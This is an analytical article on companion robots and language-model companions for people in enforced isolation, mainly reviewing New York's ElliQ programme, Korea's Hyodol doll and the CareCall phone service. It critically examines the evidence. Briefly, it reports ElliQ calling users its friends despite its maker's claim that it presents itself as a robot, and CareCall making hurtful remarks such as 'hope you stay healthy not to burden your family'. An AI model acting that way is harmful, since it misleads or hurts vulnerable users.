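# Conversational AI in prisons, eldercare and other settings of enforced isolation

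## Enforced isolation and the machines brought into it

Enforced isolation is a lack of company that a person cannot choose to end, because of custody, institutional rules, illness or frailty. It affects prisoners, as well as many care home residents, long-term hospital patients and older people too frail to go out alone. Governments, care providers and prison services now give some of these people machines for company. Some of the machines are companion robots, which may converse or only react to touch and sound. Others are conversational AI, software that holds a spoken or written dialogue. Most of the research concerns older people. Researchers have studied prisoners and long-term patients far less, although isolation in a cell or on a ward can be much more severe than in a private flat.

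### Degrees of isolation

Custody is the clearest case of enforced isolation. *Global Prison Trends 2026* (2026), an annual survey by the non-governmental organisation Penal Reform International, puts the number of people in the world's prisons on any given day at 11.7 million. Prisoners cannot choose their cellmates or their hours outside the cell, and the prison decides how often family may call or visit. The United Nations Standard Minimum Rules for the Treatment of Prisoners (the Nelson Mandela Rules) require prisons to allow contact with family and friends at regular intervals. Isolation in custody is most extreme in solitary confinement, which the rules define as 22 hours or more a day without "meaningful human contact".

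Care home residents have people around them all day, but they did not choose those people, and the home's rules shape what other company they can have. For example, *Evaluating a co-developed pet robot intervention and implementation for residents with dementia* notes that most Australian homes do not let residents keep pets. The robots in that study stand in for the animals. At least half of the residents in such homes have dementia, which further limits their opportunities.

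Illness and treatment confine patients to a hospital ward. Most stays are short, so the isolation usually ends on its own, except for long-term patients.

Frailty can confine a person to their home without any institution. Researchers tend to measure this confinement by counting outings. *Associations of Homebound State in Older Adults With Neighborhood Social Cohesion* defines "homebound" as leaving the house once a week or less over the past month. More than seven million older Americans are homebound, according to Leff, Ornstein and colleagues (2025) in *Prevalence of Robust Older Adults Among Homebound Older Adults*. Counting outings doesn't show why people stay in, so a woman who dislikes going out and a man who cannot manage the stairs both qualify, though only the man's isolation is enforced. Leff and colleagues point out that most descriptions treat all homebound people as frail,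 an assumption nobody had tested. There is also a large intermediate group, the "semi-homebound", whom *Digital Divide Among Homebound and Semi-Homebound Older Adults* describes as going out only with help or with difficulty, so their company depends on somebody else's schedule.

Older people who live alone but can come and go fall only partly within the scope of this section. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) tested a robot with lonely people in and around Tokyo who lived alone and were on average 82 years old. The study excluded anyone with a cognitive or physical impairment, and no rule kept participants at home, so they could still go out, though bereavement and distance may have left them few people to visit. Much of the evidence on companion machines comes from people like these. It applies to prisoners only with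 caution, because people living at home can phone a neighbour if a robot bores them.

### Loneliness, social isolation and the UCLA scale

Loneliness is the felt gap between the company a person has and the company they want. Social isolation is having little contact with other people, whether or not the person feels lonely. The World Health Organization's *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025) uses the same distinction and estimates that loneliness affects one in six people worldwide and social isolation up to one in three older adults.

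Loneliness and social isolation can easily occur without each other. A prisoner in a crowded dormitory may be very lonely, while a widower who sees his daughter only on Sundays may be content. The difference matters for companion machines because a robot could make someone feel less lonely while their contact with people stayed the same or shrank. Detecting this requires measuring both loneliness and isolation. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026) did so by pairing loneliness questions with the Lubben Social Network Scale, which covers contact with family and friends, chances to discuss private matters and the availability of help. Few other studies have measured both. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026)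 reviewed 17 studies of older people without cognitive impairment. Twelve measured loneliness, but none measured social isolation with a validated scale.

Ten of those twelve used some version of the UCLA (University of California, Los Angeles) Loneliness Scale. The psychologist Daniel Russell presented its current 20-item form in *UCLA Loneliness Scale (Version 3)* (1996). Respondents answer each question with a number from 1 (never) to 4 (always). Eleven questions describe loneliness, such as "How often do you feel left out?" and "How often do you ..." The other nine describe its opposite, such as "How often do you feel close to people?" The researcher subtracts each answer to these nine from 5, so that a higher number always means more loneliness. The total runs from 20 to 80. Someone who answers "sometimes" (3) to every question scores 3 on each of the eleven loneliness questions and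 2 on each of the nine reversed ones, for a total of 51.

Researchers have not agreed on a score above which a person counts as lonely. *Frailty Assessment and Its Impact on Loneliness among Older Adults* classes scores over 43 as high loneliness, while *Psychological Problems and Academic Motivation in University Students* sets the threshold for more than normal loneliness at 47, so a score of 45 is high in the first study but no more than normal in the second. Georgetown University's *Loneliness*, a guide to a three-question version scored from 3 to 9, reports that researchers have often classed people at 6 or above as lonely. Murayama and Takase also set their entry mark at 6, but their three-question form runs from 3 to 12, which makes 6 a lower bar. Changes in score within one study are therefore safer to interpret than labels compared across studies.

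The full scale is consistent for a questionnaire. Russell found that people's scores a year apart correlated at 0.73, and that answers to the different items were closely related (coefficient alpha between 0.89 and 0.94). The data came from students, nurses, teachers and older people, not prisoners. One item asks, "How often do you feel that you can find companionship when you want it?" A prisoner in a locked cell may truthfully answer "never" regardless of how they feel, because the answer also depends on the prison timetable. A respondent with a talking robot has to decide whether it counts as companionship.

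### Four kinds of system

Touch-responsive robots do not converse. The best known is Paro, a robotic baby seal that Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology developed on the model of animal-assisted therapy. It is 57 cm long and weighs 2.55 kg, about as much as a small newborn (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026, *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*). When someone strokes it or speaks to it, Paro moves its flippers, tilts its head, blinks and makes animal noises. It can learn a name its users give it. People can use it without speaking, so it suits those who have lost most of their speech to dementia.

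Scripted talkers speak only lines that their designers prepared. Hyodol, a soft 20-inch South Korean doll made to resemble a grandchild, began as one. *Investigating Older Adults' Use of a Socially Assistive Robot* describes a doll that talks when its owner pets it or holds its hand, and delivers programmed reminders, songs and quizzes. Early smart speakers worked in a similar way. In *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents*, Zubatiy, Pokharel and colleagues (2027) look back on trials in which they placed such speakers with older people who had mild cognitive impairment. The user had to speak first, the command had to match a template, and the device remembered nothing from earlier conversations. When one user mentioned a 49th wedding anniversary and asked for gift ideas, the speaker replied, "I don't know how to help with that".

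Scripts let someone check every sentence before a vulnerable person hears it. *Co-STAR* (2026) describes a home robot for people with dementia that combines modern speech recognition, tuned to the hesitations of dementia speech, with robot text prepared entirely before deployment.

In an operator-mediated system, a human worker, out of sight, writes or chooses the machine's words. In the Tokyo trial, participants spoke to a small robot called BOCCO emo, which sent their voice messages to trained operators and read the operators' written replies aloud. Operators worked in shifts to cover all hours, so the person replying changed with the day and time. Any benefit from such a system comes partly from human attention and can't be credited to software alone.

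The fourth kind is the companion built on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to generate a likely continuation of whatever text it receives. It can talk about nearly anything, and no one has approved its sentences in advance. Satake and colleagues reviewed 17 studies from a search that ended in November 2024, and only one used such a model. Most of the pooled evidence is therefore about simpler machines than those now available.

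Machines sold under the same product name can be of different kinds. BOCCO emo carried operators' messages in Tokyo flats, but in *Effect of a communication robot in the prevention of postoperative delirium* it stood at hospital bedsides, where it returned greetings and gave the time and the weather forecast. Hyodol is another example, as it has since gained an upgraded chatbot.

### How a language-model companion works

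The device must first detect when the user has finished speaking. ARC, a tablet-based care assistant for older adults in *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026), waits for three seconds of silence because its designers expected slow speech and long pauses. The wait has to be long enough to avoid cutting speakers off but short enough to keep the conversation moving. ARC's model takes in speech and produces speech directly. Other companions, such as MeBo, described in *MeBo Leaves a Piece of You Behind* (2026), use one program to turn speech into text, a language model to compose the reply, and another program to read it aloud. The user can interrupt MeBo while it is talking.

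The model writes each reply from a prompt, the text that the software assembles at each turn. A prompt usually contains the user's latest words, instructions about tone and safety, and some background on the user. That background makes a companion seem to know the user. The model keeps no information about the user between requests, so other software has to store what matters and put it back into the prompt.

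For every turn, MeBo gathers unresolved matters, the current conversation, relevant memories and guidance on how to respond. It finds relevant memories through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a store for entries close in meaning to the current remark and gives them to the model. ARC uses less detail, drawing on a profile from a first-day survey and summaries of earlier sessions. The dementia-care robot in *An Edge-Host-Cloud Architecture for Robot-Agnostic, Caregiver-in-the-Loop Personalized Cognitive Exercise* (2026) uses a profile that includes emotional triggers and caregiving preferences, along with estimates of the user's mood from face and voice. In any of these designs, a false entry can enter the prompt with the same status as a true one, and a user with dementia may be unable to correct it.

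Companions can also start a conversation. The software prompts the model at a set hour, or when a question about a doctor's visit is overdue, and the model writes the remark. Zubatiy and colleagues are now testing a companion called Robin in an assisted living community. Twice a day, at times each participant picks, it checks in with weather, community activities and reminders. One participant asked, "Do I have to do anything or will it *just work*?" The question is awkward for researchers, who used to count interactions as a sign of success, because the log looks the same whether a resident heard the reminder and didn't answer or was out of the room.

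Some systems pass information to other people. After each session, ARC's software produces a full transcript and a summary that includes safety signals. Hyodol shares all its monitoring data with guardians and local welfare centres through an app, according to *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults*. But the bedside robot in the delirium trial could not alert the nurses even when a patient told it about an emergency. Automatic warnings are also not always worth having. In *Detection of depression risk among older adults using home-deployed socially assistive robots*, researchers tried to flag depression risk from patterns of Hyodol use. They caught most people at risk but raised many false alarms, each of which could lead a health centre to follow up unnecessarily.

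### Why institutions want them

Staff shortages are the reason most often given for introducing these machines. People aged 65 and over make up 29.1% of Japan's population, and Inoue and colleagues link the government's promotion of care robots to a shortage of care workers that the government expects to continue. South Korea subsidises digital technology in public old-age care for the same reason, according to *Mysterious cohabitation with socially assistive robots among three underserved groups*. Prisons also struggle to recruit. Penal Reform International reports that officials in England and Wales met large technology companies in July 2025 to discuss overcrowding and staff shortages, and that the ideas discussed included using robots to manage prisoners.

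Machines are also available at night. In *Huggable integrated socially assistive robots*, a study of the Hyodol robot in long-term care, a caregiver remarked, "We can't be present 24/7". Several US state prison systems offer an AI therapy assistant on tablets at any hour, while few prisons could keep human therapists available around the clock.

Cost is the least clear of the motives. Inoue and colleagues cite an analysis in which Paro was a cost-effective treatment for agitation compared with group activities and sensory interventions. That finding covers only one robot and one symptom, and a companion that needs operators on shift or staff to check false alarms has quite different costs.

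None of these reasons shows that the machine improves the wellbeing of the person receiving it. Wellbeing covers depression, agitation and distress as well as loneliness.

Consent is also a concern in these settings. Many recipients control few of their options, and refusing leaves them with a poor alternative, perhaps an empty evening. Some cannot give formal consent at all. In the Paro trial by Inoue and colleagues, relatives or legal guardians signed the consent forms, and the researchers confirmed consent verbally with residents where they could. Staff also excluded anyone who showed signs of aversion when the robot appeared.

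Another concern is substitution, in which a machine takes the place of human contact that would otherwise have happened. The caregivers who praised Hyodol also said that it could not replace human care, but managers with shifts to fill may disagree. A robot that talks to a resident at three in the morning, when nobody would have visited, displaces no human contact, but at teatime the same robot might replace ten minutes with a care worker.

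## New York State's ElliQ robots for older people living alone

ElliQ is a companion robot for older people, made by the Israeli company Intuition Robotics. It resembles a small table lamp, with a faceless head that swivels and lights up beside a touch screen. In May 2022 the New York State Office for the Aging, which helps older residents get non-medical support, announced that it would give the robot to more than 800 people, as Lodewick (2022) reported in *New York is turning into Japan by giving robots to old people*. Recipients pay nothing. Other states have given out ElliQ, but in mid-2024 only New York offered it statewide, according to The Star's *For older people who are lonely, is the solution a robot friend?* (2024). Intuition Robotics (2026) announced that by July 2026 Washington State was also reimbursing it statewide.

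The recipients live at home, and their isolation varies widely. In *She was overwhelmed with loneliness after losing her husband of 65 years*, Fry (2023) interviews Marie Defrancesco, an 82-year-old who is homebound because of leg problems but has friends in her housing complex. In *Chatty new AI-based companion robots are being used to helps seniors fight loneliness*, a blind 92-year-old woman in hospice care told Spencer (2023) that she had plenty of human contact. She played the organ at two churches and had visitors every day, but she wanted a voice to talk to after they left.

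### Choosing recipients and placing the robots

The state asked local offices for the aging to choose the people who would benefit most, according to HomeCare (2022). WAMC's *New York matches AI robots to isolated seniors* (2023) describes how staff in Dutchess County worked with case managers to match robots to clients. They asked questions about loneliness and isolation, such as "How often do you feel that no one really ..." They also consulted any caregivers and ruled out people with Alzheimer's disease or other dementias. Recipients need Wi-Fi and have to speak English, the only language the New York devices offered, according to Hoodline's *Lonely New York Seniors Turn To Talking Robots For Company* (2026). These conditions probably exclude some of the most isolated people in the state.

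Allison Marziliano, who studies loneliness at Northwell Health, questioned the screening. She told WAMC that very lonely people tend to be less willing to talk to others, so a robot could set back their social lives. If she is right, the answers that make someone look like a good candidate could also be signs of that risk.

Placement was slow at first. Fry reported that by September 2023, sixteen months after the announcement, the state had placed a little over 300 of a planned 834 robots. In December of that year, Spencer put the number at 750 of the 900 that the state had acquired. By mid-2024 roughly 900 devices had been distributed, according to Intuition Robotics' chief executive, Dor Skuler, though Hoodline still gave Spencer's count as current in March 2026. Since January 2024 the state had also sent about 30 robots to assisted-living facilities, in a separate programme to help people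 return to independent living. *Forget Gen Z* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the main programme was still running in August 2026.

The two-year rollout cost $1.4 million, and by 2024 the programme had become a regular item in the state budget at about $700,000 a year, or roughly $780 for each of 900 robots. Private customers have paid between $30 and $60 a month at different times, plus a $250 joining fee. Fry gives the median wage of American direct care workers as $15.43 an hour, so $780 a year would pay a care worker for about one hour a week.

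### How ElliQ starts a conversation

Unlike most voice assistants, which wait for a command, ElliQ monitors the room through a camera and a microphone, and its software decides when to speak and what to suggest. In *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness*, Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues (2024) write that the software takes into account the user's behaviour, an estimate of their mood, their response to earlier suggestions and what is happening at that point in the day. When someone walks in, the robot's head turns and lights up, and it may offer a greeting, a joke or a reminder to take medication. The suggestions change as the software builds a profile of the user. Anthony Niemiec, an 88-year-old widower in Beacon, has had his ElliQ for about four years. Each morning it asks how he slept, then may talk about the weather or suggest exercise.

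ElliQ starts conversations itself, so it has to speak often enough to be company without becoming a nuisance. In 2018 and 2019 Intuition Robotics placed early versions with about 200 people aged 62 to 97 in California and Florida, and used the results to adjust how often the robot spoke unprompted and what it offered. The company did not publish the results academically. Users can make the robot less talkative in its settings.

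ElliQ also plays music, runs quizzes and hosts video calls. It is not a medical device and does not call emergency services by itself, but it can contact people the user knows. When Dorothy Elicati, an 84-year-old widow, fell in her television room, the robot detected her call for help and phoned her neighbour, then her daughter.

ElliQ's conversation has changed since the first deliveries. In September 2023 Skuler was still considering how to build generative AI into the product. Later versions hold "freewheeling conversations", according to AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health*. In May 2024 Monica Perez, a user in Beacon, told her ElliQ that she felt "blue" because her friends lived far away. The robot asked what she missed about seeing them and suggested a virtual get-together. Survey results from mid-2023 therefore probably describe a robot with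 more limited conversation than the one recipients have now. The company updates the software every three or four weeks. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* points out that outsiders cannot tell how the software learns from users, because it is proprietary. Recipients also depend on the company staying in business, and the makers of Jibo, an earlier, similar-looking home robot, went out of business.

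### The "95% reduction in loneliness"

On 1 August 2023 the Office for the Aging (NYSOFA) published a press release titled "NYSOFA's Rollout of AI Companion Robot ElliQ Shows 95% Reduction in Loneliness", along with an engagement report dated July 2023. Greg Olsen, the office's director, repeated the claim to WAMC, and in 2026 Hoodline was still reporting a reduction of roughly 95%.

The Star's article quotes the state's report as finding that 95% of users called the robots "helpful in reducing loneliness and improving well-being". Olsen similarly told Fry that 95% of users reported a reduction in loneliness. Neither account mentions a loneliness score.

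Broadbent and colleagues trace the figure to 107 older New Yorkers who had the robot for at least 30 days, so it represents about 102 people. The Altamont Enterprise's *State lauds use of 'empathetic' robots in care of elderly* said the report was based on 800 users, which was about the planned size of the programme and far more than the number of robots the state had placed.

None of these accounts gives the exact question that the 107 people answered. The best clue is a wider survey of 173 ElliQ users from programmes in the United States and Canada, including some of the same New Yorkers. It used a short questionnaire called the CoBot-I-7, which Intuition Robotics and its partners chose because they considered the alternatives too complex. In that survey, 80% agreed or strongly agreed that they felt less lonely in the robot's company. Someone could agree with this whether the robot had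 helped them a little or a lot.

An invented example shows how much the wording matters. Suppose twenty people each score 50 on the 20-to-80 UCLA Loneliness Scale before they receive a robot, and a few months later nineteen score 49 and one still scores 50. Ninety-five per cent of the group are less lonely, but the average score has fallen by only about 2%, to 49.05. The score itself cannot fall by 95%, because the minimum is 20. Even a 95% fall in the 30 points above that minimum would bring the average down to 21.5, with nearly everyone giving the least lonely answer to nearly every question.

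The state could have measured a change in scores. The question about being known well, which Dutchess County staff asked applicants, is an item on the UCLA scale. So is another question from the same assessment, "How often do you feel that you are no longer close to anyone?" Asking both again after six months would have given a crude before-and-after comparison.

### Who answered, and who asked

The 107 people were probably not typical of everyone offered a robot. Case managers had judged them suitable, and they had accepted the robot, which many people wary of a talking machine would have refused. The 30-day minimum then excluded anyone who gave up in the first few weeks.

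The wider survey gives some idea of how much this selection could matter. The organisers approached 278 users, and the 173 who answered had used the robot on more days than those who did not. About 138 people, or 80% of those who answered, said they felt less lonely with the robot. The share among all 278 could be anywhere from 50% to 87%, depending on what the other 105 would have said. Broadbent and colleagues recommend following up such non-responders.

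The state also did not track loneliness over the same months in a control group of similar people without a robot. Elicati's husband of 65 years died in November 2022, and her ElliQ arrived about six months later. She credits the robot with getting her through, and she may be right, but grief often eases in the first year anyway. Defrancesco already had a robotic dog from the same state office and visits from a home health worker. People whom staff select because they are lonely also tend to report less loneliness later, simply because they were chosen at a low point.

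The state could have set up a comparison group without denying anyone a robot. It still had hundreds of robots to place more than a year into the programme, so it could have chosen the order of delivery at random and asked the same questions of people who were still waiting. Researchers have run controlled trials of other companion devices, including the one in Tokyo.

ElliQ's maker was closely involved in producing the evidence. Broadbent and colleagues list ElliQ as the author of the July 2023 engagement report, and Skuler is one of eight co-authors on their own paper. In the wider survey, the robot asked users the questions. This is convenient for people who struggle with forms, but it may discourage frank answers. Skuler told WAMC that he designed ElliQ to be clear that it is a robot, "not your friend". Yet Elicati recalled it telling her "I think we're friends now" before asking to call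 her Peanut, and in WHYY's *To relieve loneliness, AI companion robots move in with seniors*, Niemiec's robot calls him its best friend. Users on such friendly terms with the robot may find it unkind to tell it that it has not helped.

### Use and benefit

The state's and the company's other figures measure use. The Altamont Enterprise, citing the state's report, wrote that people used ElliQ more than 30 times a day, six days a week, for 23 minutes a day. In September 2023, Olsen told Fry that the average was 33.6 interactions a day, and WAMC reported 37. Heavy use months after delivery does show that many recipients had not abandoned the robot the way people often abandon gadgets.

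However, 37 interactions in 23 minutes average about 37 seconds each, which is enough for a greeting or a reminder but not for much of a conversation. The robot also starts many of the exchanges itself, so the count depends partly on how often its designers programmed it to speak. According to the state, more than 75% of interactions related to improving users' social, physical or mental wellbeing. That figure classifies interactions by their purpose, so it includes a breathing exercise whether or not it calms the user.

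Intuition Robotics' *The Impact Of The State-Funded Program On Older New Yorkers' Quality Of Life* presents these usage figures as evidence of impact and includes Olsen's remark that "The data speaks for itself".

Martha Lipham's case shows why use of the robot is an imperfect measure of its benefit. Lipham uses a wheelchair and lives in a senior housing complex in Elmira, where a volunteer who visited her had signed her up for ElliQ. She liked the complex's bingo night, but she liked ElliQ better than the other players, and one Thursday she stayed in to talk to it instead. She told WAMC that she loved the robot and had become less interested in going outside. That evening would look like a success in a usage log, and Lipham was happy with it and may well have felt less lonely, but she spent less time with people. Her experience may not be typical, since 56% of respondents in the wider survey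 agreed that the robot helped them connect with others.

### Recipients it did not suit

ElliQ is distinctive for speaking unprompted, but Broadbent and colleagues report that this surprised or annoyed some users. They also report that the robot works best for people who live alone and do not consider themselves socially active. Elicati, who likes the robot very much, was frustrated that it interrupted her conversations with visitors whenever someone said its name. She also kept personal matters from it because she did not quite trust a listening device. Niemiec sometimes tells his ElliQ to leave him alone for a while.

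Rosemary Uzzo, a Westchester resident with an active social life, enjoyed having ElliQ read poetry to her but told WAMC that the robot might not be for "the Rosemarys of the world", who want facts and history. Newer versions may suit her better.

Other people reject companion robots entirely. When University of Melbourne researchers interviewed older people about them, one said they would throw ElliQ "out the back door", and some found such machines patronising, although others welcomed the idea. A survey of New York users is unlikely to include people who object to the robot, because they would have turned it down.

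### Why the state continued

Olsen argued mainly that the alternative to a robot is often nobody. "I can't snap my fingers and make somebody show up at Mrs. Jones' house," he told Fry. He insisted that the robots supplement human help rather than replace it, and the office also runs friendly-visitor schemes and telephone trees. His argument is a reasonable one for trying the robot, particularly with someone like Defrancesco, who cannot easily go out to find company.

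Olsen's financial case is weaker. He cited an estimate that social isolation costs Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, almost $7 billion a year, and he called ElliQ cost-effective compared with other efforts. But nobody has shown how much of that cost the robots remove. Any savings to Medicare would also go mainly to the federal government, while New York pays for the robots.

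Broadbent and colleagues wrote in 2024 that randomised controlled trials were still needed to establish whether ElliQ works better than other approaches. AARP's more recent article on ElliQ mentions an eight-week study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which companion robots improved the wellbeing of 70 older Americans, but it does not name the robot, so the study cannot substitute for a trial of ElliQ. Researchers at the University of Texas Medical Branch are evaluating technology for isolation and other problems of ageing, according to the Sealy Center on Aging's *The Future of Aging at Home Starts Here* (2026).

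State legislators have worried more about data than about effectiveness. In 2024 Kristen Gonzalez, who chaired the state senate's technology committee, said the government had to explain how it stored, used and protected users' information. The company told Spencer in 2023 that it heard none of the conversations and that the information stayed on each owner's device. Broadbent and colleagues, however, write that the programmes they studied, including New York's, collected all usage and interaction data for research and product improvement. Users had agreed to this by accepting ElliQ's privacy policy and terms of service.

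## South Korea's talking dolls and automated check-in calls

New York gave out ElliQ mainly for company, but South Korean local governments also want their machines to help them notice when someone living alone is in trouble. The share of older South Koreans who live alone rose from 16% in 2000 to 22.1% in 2024, according to Inquirer's *Can AI robots replace family?*. Officials worry about "lonely deaths", in which people die alone, and a national law focuses on finding and supporting those at risk.

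Hyodol, a soft doll that talks like a grandchild, and CLOVA CareCall, an automated phone call from the South Korean internet company Naver, serve both purposes. Most recipients live alone and many are poor. They can go out if they are well enough, so their isolation is only partly enforced, but illness, bereavement and lost work leave many with hardly anyone to talk to.

### What Hyodol records

Hyodol has touch sensors in its head, hands, ears and body, as well as microphones and motion sensors. Each day it asks about mood, pain, meals, medication and sleep. *Investigating Older Adults' Use of a Socially Assistive Robot* describes how it reminds its owner to take a pill and asks them to hold its hand once they have. When it senses the front door opening, it says "welcome home! I've been waiting for you", according to *Perceptions and experiences of Korean American older adults with companion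 robots*.

Hyodol's app shows guardians and welfare centres data from the same sensors. In a deployment at three welfare centres in 2024, a web-based system also recorded every exchange and let staff look for inactivity. Inactivity could mean that the owner was ill, away from home or bored with the doll, or that the doll had broken, so someone had to check.

Many local governments hand out companion robots through welfare centres, though it is unclear how many Hyodol dolls are now in use. Some owners grow so fond of their doll that they knit clothes for it or tuck it in at night. Older people who spoke to Inquirer called their robots "human" or "family".

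### Depression and loneliness among Hyodol users

*Socially assistive humanoid robots for home care*, by Lee, Nam and colleagues, followed 116 poor and isolated older people who used Hyodol for six months. In a larger report, Lee's group assessed 180 people before the doll arrived and again after three and six months. At three months, participants had fewer depressive symptoms and a better health-related quality of life, but at six months neither measure differed significantly from the start.

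A later and larger study, *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, did find an improvement after about six months. Its 278 participants lived in rural and medically underserved areas and averaged 81 years old. Nearly nine in ten were women, and 93% lived alone. Their average score on a 15-point depression questionnaire fell from 6.69 to 5.05, and the number at high risk of depression fell from 92 to 51. Loneliness fell less, from 44.0 to 41.3 on the 20-to-80 UCLA scale.

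The study had no comparison group, and other things changed over the same months. The first survey took place in winter and the second between July and November. Participants were also receiving home care visits and remote video sessions about their mood, some of them with a psychiatrist. They had all agreed to receive mental healthcare, so some, like New York's ElliQ recipients, may have joined at a low point. None of the 17 studies that Satake and colleagues reviewed, two of them on Hyodol, kept assessors unaware of who had used a machine.

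The 21 people who most often started a chat with the doll improved by 4.7 points on the depression questionnaire, while the 22 who did so least often improved by 1.0. Chatting may have helped, but people whose mood lifted for other reasons may also have felt more like talking. Among the 14 participants whom clinicians diagnosed with significant depressive symptoms, neither depression nor loneliness changed significantly. The researchers suggest that the doll on its own suits people with mild symptoms.

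Beyond Hyodol, existing reviews of AI interventions for loneliness also report inconsistent results, as Zhang and Qin note in *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (2026).

### Why an early improvement might fade

The usual explanation for results like those of Lee's group is that people enjoy a device partly because it is new, and the enjoyment fades as they get used to it. Nagata, Satake and colleagues (2026), in *Case report*, interpret the Hyodol result this way and say their own results follow the same pattern. They placed RoBoHoN, a small talking robot, with five Japanese women aged 85 to 90 for 18 months. The women all lived alone and had mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis. Several were less lonely at four months, but the researchers conclude that the improvement did not last.

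The women's individual scores support that conclusion only in part. Their average on the UCLA scale fell from 43.2 at the start to 36.0 at four months and was 37.4 at 18 months. All five still scored lower at 18 months than at the start, but two had risen back to within three points of their starting scores. The starting scores are also hard to interpret, because the women had already used the robot for two to five months before the researchers took it away for two months. Some of the novelty had presumably worn off by then, and missing the robot may have made the women lonelier just before the first measurement.

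There are several other ways to explain the fading result with Hyodol:

- **Attention from people.** A new doll arrives with a visit, instructions and questions from researchers. If that attention caused the early improvement, it would fade as the visits became rarer, whatever the doll did.
- **Outside events.** The COVID-19 pandemic overlapped with some of the research on Hyodol, and another study found that the doll reduced depressive symptoms less during the pandemic than before it. Worsening circumstances between the third and sixth months could have hidden a benefit that was still there.
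- **Statistics.** A significant result at three months and a non-significant one at six do not prove that the effect shrank. The second estimate may simply have been less precise, for example because people had dropped out.
- **Repetition.** Users may have heard everything the doll had to offer. One of the five Japanese women declined to keep her robot because its conversation was repetitive. Better software could fix this, whereas no device can stay new.

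A comparison group without dolls would help rule out outside events such as the pandemic, which would have affected both groups. Testing the last explanation requires a doll that can say more things.

### Hyodol with a language model

Hyodol's users often complained that its rule-based software could not hold a natural conversation. *Mysterious cohabitation with socially assistive robots among three underserved groups* followed 12 people who used a version with a language-model chatbot from April to December 2024. Four were older adults, four were middle-aged men on low incomes and four had severe disabilities. The researchers chose them because they talked to the doll regularly, so the study cannot show how many people lose interest.

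The 12 participants produced 13,403 exchanges, more than a third of them from one 57-year-old man. At first they mostly gave the doll commands, such as "Sing a song". After several months they asked how it felt. Older users treated it as a member of the family, while the middle-aged men treated it more like a friend and told it things such as "I'm not happy".

Conversation did not reliably make them less lonely. Some of the older and disabled participants improved modestly, but several of the men who talked to the doll a lot were as lonely as before or lonelier. The researchers suggest that a close relationship with a robot can make people more aware of what is missing from their lives. The men may also have talked more because they were getting lonelier. With only four men and no comparison group, it is impossible to tell which came first, but the study shows that heavy use is a poor sign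 of benefit. It also gives no reason to assume that a better chatbot would have prevented the fading that Lee's group found.

### CareCall's weekly phone call

CareCall works by telephone, so it needs no new device in the home. It began during the pandemic as a much simpler system. *CareCall* (2020) describes software that made twice-daily calls to people who had been in contact with infected patients and asked yes-or-no questions about fever and breathing problems. Naver later added a language model, and the service for isolated people started in a district of Busan in November 2021. The latest available figure, from October 2022, is about 6,000 people receiving calls.

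CareCall phones people once or twice a week and chats for two or three minutes about daily life. In the version Seoul tested in 2022, the language model received the conversation so far and 20 relevant example dialogues before each reply. The examples steered the model towards suitable topics and a polite tone. After the call, other software rated the person's meals, sleep, general health, outings and exercise as positive, negative or unknown. It also flagged possible emergencies, such as chest pain or difficulty breathing.

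Seoul hired 14 part-time workers to check the results on a dashboard and listen to the recordings of 301 people. All were in their 40s to 60s, the age group with the city's highest share of solitary deaths, and most were on income support. If something sounded wrong, the worker phoned the person and, if necessary, wrote a report for local welfare staff. The trial added to the calls officials already made, so it did not reduce human contact.

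### What users, workers and developers wanted

Jo, Epstein and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Deploying Conversational AI*, observed focus groups with 14 users in Seoul and interviewed users, part-time workers and developers. Two of the four authors worked for Naver, where Jo did the research as an intern. The focus groups included only people who had answered nearly all their calls, so those who disliked CareCall are largely missing.

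Many of these users wanted someone to talk to. One had barely spoken to anyone since losing a job the year before and liked being asked about their health. Another found the machine easier to talk to than friends, who might suggest going out to dinner, an invitation that was hard to turn down.

Several users were afraid of dying alone, and one had applied for every check-up call available. Users also asked CareCall for practical help, including free lunches, refrigerator repairs and someone to go with them to the doctor. When one person said they were ill and short of money and asked to talk to a human who could help, CareCall suggested seeing a doctor.

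The part-time workers were glad not to make every call themselves, and one compared CareCall to a patrol that went ahead and reported back. But they had no power to arrange lunches or transport and could only pass the requests on. Where welfare officers monitored the calls, they could act directly. A developer recalled officers who noticed from the call logs that someone needed food and enrolled that person in a lunch programme.

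Local officials wanted CareCall to ask particular questions, such as ones about medication or signs of dementia. The developers could not guarantee that it would, because the language model composed its own questions. Adding training examples would only make the desired questions more likely. In January 2023, NAVER's *CLOVA CareCall Introduces Task-Oriented Dialogues to Provide Customized Care* announced a partial solution that combined free conversation with set dialogues, the first of which covered weather-related disasters.

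CareCall's developers worried most about what the model might say. It invited people to go hiking or to a karaoke bar with it, and told one person, "Hope you stay healthy not to burden your family". The developers refused to connect CareCall to the emergency services because they did not trust it to detect every emergency. The decision was defensible, but many frightened users wanted that connection more than any other feature.

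### What changed when CareCall could remember

The first version with a language model stored nothing between calls, so it kept asking people with severe back pain whether they had been for a walk. In September 2022 Naver added a memory for five topics: health, meals, sleep, pets and places visited. After each call, the software summarised what the person had said and updated the old entries, so the next call could include a question such as "How does your leg feel?"

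Jo, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Long-Term Memory on Self-Disclosure*, compared the first ten weeks of CareCall's calls to 66 people who had the version with long-term memory and 81 who did not. Details about health problems came up 342 times in 576 calls with memory and 182 times in 676 calls without it. Users of the memory version also thanked CareCall more often, and their calls lasted 88 seconds on average, compared with 75 for the other group. They mentioned sleep less often, perhaps because each call ended after 15 exchanges and health took up more of them.

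Some of this difference probably comes from how the researchers chose the groups. They removed 27 people from the memory group because CareCall had never referred back to anything they had said, but made no matching exclusion from the other group. People who say little give the software less to remember, so the remaining memory users were probably more talkative to begin with. The two groups also came from different districts and used CareCall at different times of year.

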